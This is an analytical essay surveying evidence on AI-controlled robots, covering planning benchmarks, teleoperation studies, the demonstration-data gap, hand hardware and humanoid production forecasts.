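A general model can also choose a robot's actions and leave the movements to a separate controller, as Binder expects. Andon Labs created *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) to test only how well a model chooses actions. The model directs a small wheeled robot with no arms. The robot's own software handles navigation, so the model only has to choose commands such as driving to a point on a map or taking a photo.

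The robot's job is to deliver butter in an office. The benchmark tests five parts of the job separately, as well as the whole delivery. In one task, the model has to notice a bag marked "keep refrigerated" and infer that it contains the butter. In another, the person who ordered the butter has moved, and the model has to notice and ask where they went. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people also controlled the robot through a web interface, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance.

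The people averaged 95%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40% (12 successes in 30 attempts). None of the six models ever detected that the person had moved. Models also plotted routes through walls, and Grok 4 once sent the robot to its charger six seconds after reporting the delivery, before anyone could have taken the butter.

The robot had no arms, so poor manipulation can't explain these failures. They show that in 2025 a robot with a perfect controller would still have been a poor waiter. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, a model specially trained for robots, averaged 27%, which was worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference was four successes in 30, which is only weak evidence that the special training didn't help. All these models are more than a year old.

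Sharrock and colleagues did not think weak planning was holding back the robots that companies were showing at the time. The humanoid maker Figure directed its robots with a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters. They argued that Figure would have used a bigger model if better reasoning had been the key to unloading a dishwasher. This isn't conclusive, because small models also respond faster.

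In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) measured how much a robot with arms could gain from better planning. They left its movement skills unchanged and put a general model in charge. The model gives short instructions, such as "put the red cup on the plate", either to π0.5 or to conventional software that calculates a grasp and a path. It then checks the gripper's sensor and a new photo to see whether the attempt worked, and tries something else if it didn't.

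When someone asked for a doll that wasn't in view, the model guessed that it was under a box, had the robot move the box, and found the doll. The researchers tested 30 tasks on a real robot arm, with five attempts at each. On tasks that mainly required reasoning, the success rate rose from near zero for π0.5 alone to over 90%. On simple tasks that only involved picking something up and putting it down, which the robot could already do, the rate hardly changed.

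The method gave similar benefits with seven different general models, so it doesn't depend on having the best one. In a simulator, it raised the success rate from 12.8% to 53.3%. Part of that increase may come from conventional grasping and placing tools rather than reasoning, because the general model could use these tools and π0.5 lacked them when working alone.

This approach helps a robot that handles objects well but misunderstands what people want. It wouldn't teach the imaginary expert, which already plans well, to hold a glass without crushing it.

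A more recent test also had general models control the arm. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks, with one attempt at each. In the planning tasks, a model combines ready-made operations, for example to heat an object and put it in the right place. In the manipulation tasks, which come largely from simulators, it directs an arm and gripper to place, insert or open things. These are the results for six of the ten models.

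| Model | Planning | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Fable | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-27B | 19.1% | 11.0% |

Models that were better at planning were usually better at manipulation too. Across all ten models, the correlation between planning and manipulation scores is about 0.76. This supports OpenAI's decision more than any result from the experiments with small starting models, because these ten are the kind of models OpenAI hopes to use.

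Not every mental skill predicted success at manipulation, though. Qwen-Max did almost as well as Astra on spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer, but completed less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks. Opus 5.5 was only average at planning but had the best manipulation score, although its lead over Gemini 4 Argon and Astra is small enough to be due to chance.

Even the best model failed at more than half of the manipulation tasks. Models closed the gripper without grasping the object, put things on the edge of a fixture instead of in its basin, or stopped before finishing the task. More computation didn't reliably help. A model could fix its faulty code and still not complete the task. When asked to review its work, it sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one.

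The two sets contain different tasks, and the manipulation tasks also involve some planning, so the difference between the two columns can't be attributed to poor movement alone. Huang and colleagues also did not run every model with the same limits. The scores don't show whether a general model could react quickly enough to keep hold of a real glass that had started to slip.

### Programming a robot dog

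A general model could also help robots by doing the work of a robotics engineer. In August 2025, Anthropic split eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the job alone, and got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

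By June 2026, a newer model could do most of it. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat the programming tasks three times by itself, while a researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. These are the times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed:

| Who did it | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
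| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | Just under 10 minutes |

According to Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve Claude at robotics, and the progress came from general improvements. This is good evidence that general ability carries over to writing robot software. The comparison with people is less impressive because the people were beginners.

Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and knocked it toward the starting point, but didn't correct well enough when the ball rolled the wrong way. People using a handheld controller managed this after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it automatically.

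The dog also came with its own walking software, so Claude never had to work out how to move the dog's legs. The experiment supports the moderate form of the assumption that robotics follows from general cognitive ability, in which AI speeds up robotics without making it effortless. It doesn't show that Claude could create a controller for a robotic hand.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Vision-language-action models learn movement mostly from demonstrations, which are far scarcer than web pages. *Physical AI* cites a 2025 article in *Science Robotics* by the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who called the difference a "100,000-year data gap". Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large general model.

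The number is easy to check for text. If a model trains on 11 trillion words, a person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 87,000 years to read them all.

Robots gather data in real time, so closing the gap hour for hour would take more than 4,000 years if each of the roughly 100 people collecting data at OpenAI's robotics lab in January 2026 recorded 2,000 hours a year.

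Nobody knows whether robots really need 100,000 years of data, because an hour of reading and an hour of folding laundry contain different amounts of useful information. Pretraining also means a robot doesn't have to start from nothing. Galanti and colleagues add that more demonstrations would be a poor way to fix many robot failures, such as failing to infer that a doll might be under a box.

Some researchers hope to fill the gap with simulation. Long and colleagues point out that simulated robots can practice without the cost and danger of real experiments. Ten thousand simulated arms, running at ten times normal speed, would collect 100,000 years of practice in one year. However, the practice is only as good as the simulator, and a wet cloth is much harder to simulate than a rigid block.

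Robots could also learn from the many web videos of people cooking and cleaning, but a video of someone washing a glass doesn't record how hard their fingers are pressing. Developers can still use video indirectly by starting from a model that has learned to generate it. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* finds that the same method works for both these models and vision-language models. During training, the network learns to predict what will happen in the scene as well as what to do, and developers then keep only the part that chooses the movements.

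Robots that are already at work could collect data too. If the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 ran nonstop, they would gather 100,000 years of experience in a little over six years. The 570,000 robotic arms made that year would need only about nine weeks, but an arm that makes the same weld all day yields almost no new information after the first hour. Useful data would have to come from varied work, and customers won't buy robots for varied work until the robots are good at it. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data on the job.

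The data gap may result more from today's learning methods than from robotics itself, since people learn physical skills from far less data. A twenty-year-old has been awake for only about 13 years, and the humanoids made in 2025 could together collect that many hours of experience in less than a day. However, people may start with useful instincts that a robot lacks.

If AI research produces systems that need far less data, as Cotra expects, the gap will matter much less, and current controllers will be a poor guide to what robots can do. No experiment so far has tested such a system, so none can show whether this will happen. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave every model the same demonstrations and compared their success rates.

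A more useful experiment would count how many demonstrations each new generation of general models needed to reach a fixed target, such as clearing a table nine times out of ten. A steep fall from one generation to the next would make Cotra's forecast much more plausible, but if the number stayed the same while the models kept proving new theorems, general progress would not be making robots better at learning physical skills.

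## Evidence on robot hardware and how fast robots could be built

Even if someone solved robot control tomorrow, robots would be limited by their existing hardware and by how many had been built. Teleoperation gives a rough idea of what that hardware can do.

### What people can do through a robot

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, timed people doing ten household tasks with their bare hands and by controlling a pair of robot arms. They compared several interfaces, including one that used virtual reality, with 40 attempts at each task. In the researchers' own interface, the operator moves a copy of the robot's arms, and the copy resists when software predicts a mistake.

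| Task | Bare hands | Virtual reality | Copy of the arms, with software help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding a towel | 22 seconds | 234 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Pouring water | 12 seconds | 104 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Picking up a spoon | 19 seconds | 328 seconds | 174 seconds |
| Scooping rice | 11 seconds | 74 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Successes in all ten tasks | 397 of 400 | 309 of 400 | 394 of 400 |

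The robot was six to 17 times slower than bare hands when operators controlled it through virtual reality, and about four to nine times slower when they used the better interface. Operators failed 91 times in virtual reality and six times with the better interface. Since the robot arms were the same, most of the failures in virtual reality must have come from the connection between the person and the robot. The trials with the better interface weren't a pure test of human control, though, because software helped.

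*DexDirect* (2026) shows that a poor control interface can make a robot seem less capable than it is. Ten people tried five tasks with a robot hand, spending the same amount of time on each of three interfaces. They succeeded 481 times when they held the robot's arm and guided it directly, 151 times with a smartphone-based system, and 28 times with AnyTeleop. Nobody managed to type on a keyboard through AnyTeleop, partly because the robot responded too late for quick key presses. With direct guidance, 71% of typing attempts succeeded, so an examiner who had tried only AnyTeleop might have wrongly concluded that the robot's body couldn't type.

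Another way to separate the effects of the robot's body from those of the remote connection is to replace the robot with a person. In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 volunteers scanned blood vessels themselves, through a robot, and by guiding another person from a distance. The two remote methods differed in time by only 1.8%, and direct scanning went slightly better than either. A human body is about the best available, so the robot's body seems to have hindered the operators very little, though moving an ultrasound probe doesn't require nimble fingers.

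People can also make delicate surgical movements through a robot. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026), 16 people, three of them eye surgeons, steered an instrument inside a simulated eye. Everyone reached all five targets without injuring the retina or lens, both by hand and through a robot. Using the robot took three times as long, partly because its designers had limited its speed, and people were still getting faster after four attempts.

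Robot hands do worse at tasks that depend on contact between two objects. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), beginners using a pair of robot hands picked up a peg every time but got it into its hole only 52% of the time, even though the system was designed to control force.

A humanoid must also keep its balance, which arms bolted to a table don't have to do. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal watched a person teleoperate 1X's humanoid, NEO. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes her as saying the robot nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher. According to DroneXL (2025), the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to put three items in the dishwasher. At that rate, clearing a table with 24 items would take 40 minutes.

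A perfect controller might be much faster than these operators, because it wouldn't have a person's delayed reactions or poor view through a headset, but it still couldn't overcome the robot's mechanical limits.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes two mechanical failures. The company's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt right side out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. A different hand could have fixed both problems, but no change to the controller could have. In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange without a tool, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with one, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

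### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks thinks today's humanoids won't become dexterous because they can barely feel what they touch. He describes a video of a woman who took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers anesthetized her fingertips, she took about four times as long and kept fumbling the matches. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and no robot hand has anything comparable.

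Brooks also argues that developers don't have the right data to teach robots dexterity. Machine learning worked well for speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to record them and keep what mattered. Telephone companies, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has done the same for touch. Videos don't record it, and people teleoperating a robot barely feel it. Brooks therefore expected companies such as Tesla and Figure, which planned to train robots mainly on video, to fail. He thought profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

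The sensors are part of the body, while the missing data are a problem for the controller. If an AI could learn from very little practice, it might not need recordings of touch, but for at least some tasks it would still need a hand with touch sensors.

Three months after Brooks's essay, robots were shown to do more without touch than he had suggested. Brooks had cited 15 chores that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as a "Humanoid Olympics" as an example of what robots couldn't do. Physical Intelligence's robots, which had simple grippers and no force sensors, did 11 of them, including spreading peanut butter and using a key. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson explains that a wrist camera can show how much the rubber fingers and the object bend, and the controller can infer the force from that. Holson had thought the key and the peanut butter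 would require a sense of force, and admits he "wildly underestimated" what cameras could do.

This is good evidence against the idea that robots need touch for most chores, but the robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average. Cameras also can't help a robot find keys at the bottom of a bag, an example Brooks uses.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much force feedback helps. Operators succeeded in 360 of 400 attempts with an interface that let them feel forces on the robot's arms, and in 328 of 400 with a similar one that didn't. The interfaces differed in other ways too, so force feedback may not account for the whole improvement. But even without it, operators succeeded 82% of the time.

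Other sensors might make up for a poor sense of touch, as lidar and radar make up for the weaknesses of cameras in self-driving cars. A reader of Brooks's essay suggested infrared and ultrasonic sensors, among others. Brooks replied that he did not object to these and was arguing only that ordinary cameras would not be enough.

Researchers are also starting to collect the missing data. In *Import AI 480*, Clark describes Tactus, a thin knitted glove from Meta that measures the force on a person's fingertips and tracks the hand's position even when an object hides it from view. The glove measures much less than skin does, but it could record how hard a person squeezes a wineglass.

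### Hands, batteries and wear

Making a dexterous hand that lasts is harder than making one that works in a demonstration. Each extra joint needs another small motor or cable that can break. Pras Velagapudi, technology chief of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says in Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* that the barrier is "production-grade reliability at scale". Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, where most robots still use two parallel fingers or suction cups.

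Tesla had built up a stock of Optimus humanoid robots without hands or forearms, according to TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025). Tom's Hardware also reported motors that overheated, transmissions that wore out quickly and batteries that ran down too soon. By mid-2026 Tesla had an estimated 1,000 to 1,200 of the robots in its own factories, according to IIoT World, but had sold none to other companies. Elon Musk said they were "primarily for learning and data collection".

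Researchers keep developing new robotic hands. *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) describes one with both soft and rigid parts in its fingers. A person teleoperated the hand through ten kinds of grasp, 20 times each. A grasp counted as successful if the object stayed in place when the hand turned 90 degrees. Picking up a dollar bill was among the most successful tasks, although thin, flat objects are usually hard for robots to pick up. The test shows that the hand can hold objects, but not whether it would last through a year of work.

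Independent figures for how long humanoids run between failures are hard to find, and Tesla doesn't publish how much of the time Optimus is working. iFixit lists NEO's lifetime as 2,000,000 load cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load, so a robot that folds towels might last much longer than one that lifts people. If one cycle means bending a joint once, a joint that bent every ten seconds for eight hours a day would last almost two years at normal load and five weeks at the higher one.

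1X also claims that NEO runs for four hours on a charge, according to kompas.wasmer.app. That is enough for housework, since the robot can recharge between chores, but a factory would need spare batteries or robots to cover an eight-hour shift.

At current prices, a good robot would pay for itself quickly. NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, and Binder reports that Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for about $13,500. Tesla is aiming to sell the full-size Optimus for $20,000, but it isn't available at that price.

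### How many humanoids factories are making

Output of humanoid robots is growing very quickly, but counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The table combines figures from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026), and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

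| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance, counting only Chinese companies | More than 30,000 |
| Another Chinese industry group, counting only China | More than 40,000 |

The three market research firms roughly agree, and they have less reason to exaggerate than industry groups do. According to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), Counterpoint later counted more than 16,000 humanoids from July to September, about as many as Denain and Rivière think the world made in all of 2025.

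They estimated that humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but warned that the trend was probably unreliable because it started from so few robots. The trend has continued so far. Counterpoint's figure for the first half of 2026 was almost four times that of a year earlier, about what doubling every six months would produce. But most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so rapid growth doesn't show that the robots' bodies are good enough for physical jobs.

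### The arithmetic of 100 million robots

Suppose factories make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and twice as many each year after that. If none ever breaks down, the total after *n* years is

*10,000 × (2^n − 1)*

This reaches 100 million after about 13 years. If output triples every year, the total is *5,000 × (3^n − 1)*, which reaches 100 million after about nine years.

The time needed to build 100 million robots depends much more on how fast production grows than on how many robots are made each year at the start. Starting from Counterpoint's latest pace of about 64,000 a year, it would take between 10 and 11 years if output doubled every year, and a little over seven if it tripled. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, but their output has been doubling only about every eight years. At that rate, making 100 million more would take 33 years.

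If robots wear out, only recently made ones still work. For a robot that lasts *L* years, the number still working when output doubles yearly is

*10,000 × 2^n × (1 − 2^(−L))*

The table shows how long it would take to have 100 million robots working at once, and how many new ones the world would then need each year to replace those that wear out.

| Working life of a robot | Output doubles yearly | Output triples yearly | Replacements needed per year |
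| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited | 13.3 years | 9.0 years | None |
| 5 years | 13.3 years | 9.0 years | 20 million |
| 1 year | 14.3 years | 9.4 years | 100 million |
| 6 months | 15.1 years | 9.8 years | 200 million |
| 1 month | 17.4 years | 11.2 years | 1.2 billion |

Short working lives delay the milestone only a little, because when output doubles every year, half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old. They matter more after the milestone is reached. If robots lasted only a month, factories would have to make 1.2 billion a year to keep 100 million working. Repairs would greatly reduce that number. If robots spent as long in repair as at work, the world would need twice as many, which would add about a year if output is doubling annually.

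Output probably could not double for 13 years in a row. Factories would be making about 50 million robots a year by then, and a shortage of any one part could stop the growth.

### Limits on factories and parts

Denain and Rivière looked for the parts that would run out first. The world makes more than enough cameras and batteries, but not enough precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Even if all existing reducer factories supplied only robot makers, they would make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Dexterous hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies did the same, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

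Denain and Rivière think a company could build a new factory in China in six to nine months if money were not a constraint, whereas it would usually take two years or more elsewhere. Converting a car factory can be quicker. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest.

They then imagine that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030, making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusual luck. These estimates draw partly on past increases in production, such as that of tanks in the Second World War. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times.

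If output reached five million humanoids a year and then doubled annually, it would reach 100 million a year a little over four years later, around 2035. This assumes people still run the factories. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to speed up production only after the first few waves.

Manufacturers can be slower than such estimates imply. Musk predicted that early production of Optimus would be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*).

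### When robots build robots

Robots that could do factory work would remove the limit on the number of workers. Binder estimated how fast an economy could then grow, using US government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. In his model, robots and computer chips replace the workers, and the economy puts everything it makes into producing more machines. A steel mill, for instance, needs electricity, ore and robots, which other industries have to produce first. His estimate is the fastest growth rate at which every industry can still get what it needs.

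Binder finds that such an economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction takes time. Reinvesting only half of its output would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months. He assumes no new technology, but he assumes that robot bodies are good enough for the work and that an AI can control them well.

Poor durability would matter less in this model than it does to someone buying a single robot. Binder says robots and chips make up such a small part of total output that even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely slow growth. A robot that wore out ten times sooner would cost roughly ten times as much per year of work, so a fragile robot might still be good enough.

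A fully automated economy would take time to build, because today's factories mostly make things other than robots and robot makers would have to compete for scarce machine tools. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity generation would take about four years to double. His robot forecast is faster than Denain and Rivière's, but it includes machines other than humanoids.

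Robots that build robots wouldn't necessarily multiply faster than humanoids do now. If their number doubled every year, that would be slower than the current doubling every six months. Humanoid makers can grow this fast because they are tiny and can buy parts from a huge economy that people built. Once robots made up much of the economy, their number could grow only as fast as the mines and power plants that supplied them.

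Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill consider much faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discussing the case for doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources might impose. In their account, AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves without people, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. If robots doubled every week, going from 10,000 to 100 million would take 13 weeks instead of 13 years.

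Weekly doubling is much more speculative than Binder's estimate, which is based on production methods that already exist. A factory that takes six months to build can't double its own capacity every week, so the machines would have to be radically different from today's. Nobody has built a factory that works with atomic precision at anything like this scale.

### From working prototype to wide use

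Driverless taxis and delivery robots show how long it can take to turn a working prototype into something people use every day. Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. Much of that time went into making the controller reliable, so better AI might shorten the wait for household robots. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee expected that even with working software, Waymo would need years more to build enough cars and get regulators' approval.

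Starship's sidewalk robots are a better precedent for what would happen once the control problem was solved. Lee suspects that repairs and low profits kept them from spreading faster. If so, household robots could spread slowly for the same reasons, even with a perfect controller.

Holson used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away, and now thinks they are at least six years away. He changed his mind because robots did his chores so soon, but he expects making them reliable and safe to take much longer than demonstrating them.

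A robot's safety depends on its body as well as its controller. A walking robot has to push hard against the floor to recover its balance, and it falls over if it loses power. Brooks calculates that a humanoid twice as tall weighs eight times as much, so it needs eight times as much energy to move in the same way. It also has twice as far to fall, so it would hit a person with about 16 times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot.

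A robot must come closer than three meters to help a care-home resident out of bed. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base, which don't fall over when the power fails but can't climb stairs. A single-floor care home might therefore be able to use robots years before an ordinary house could.
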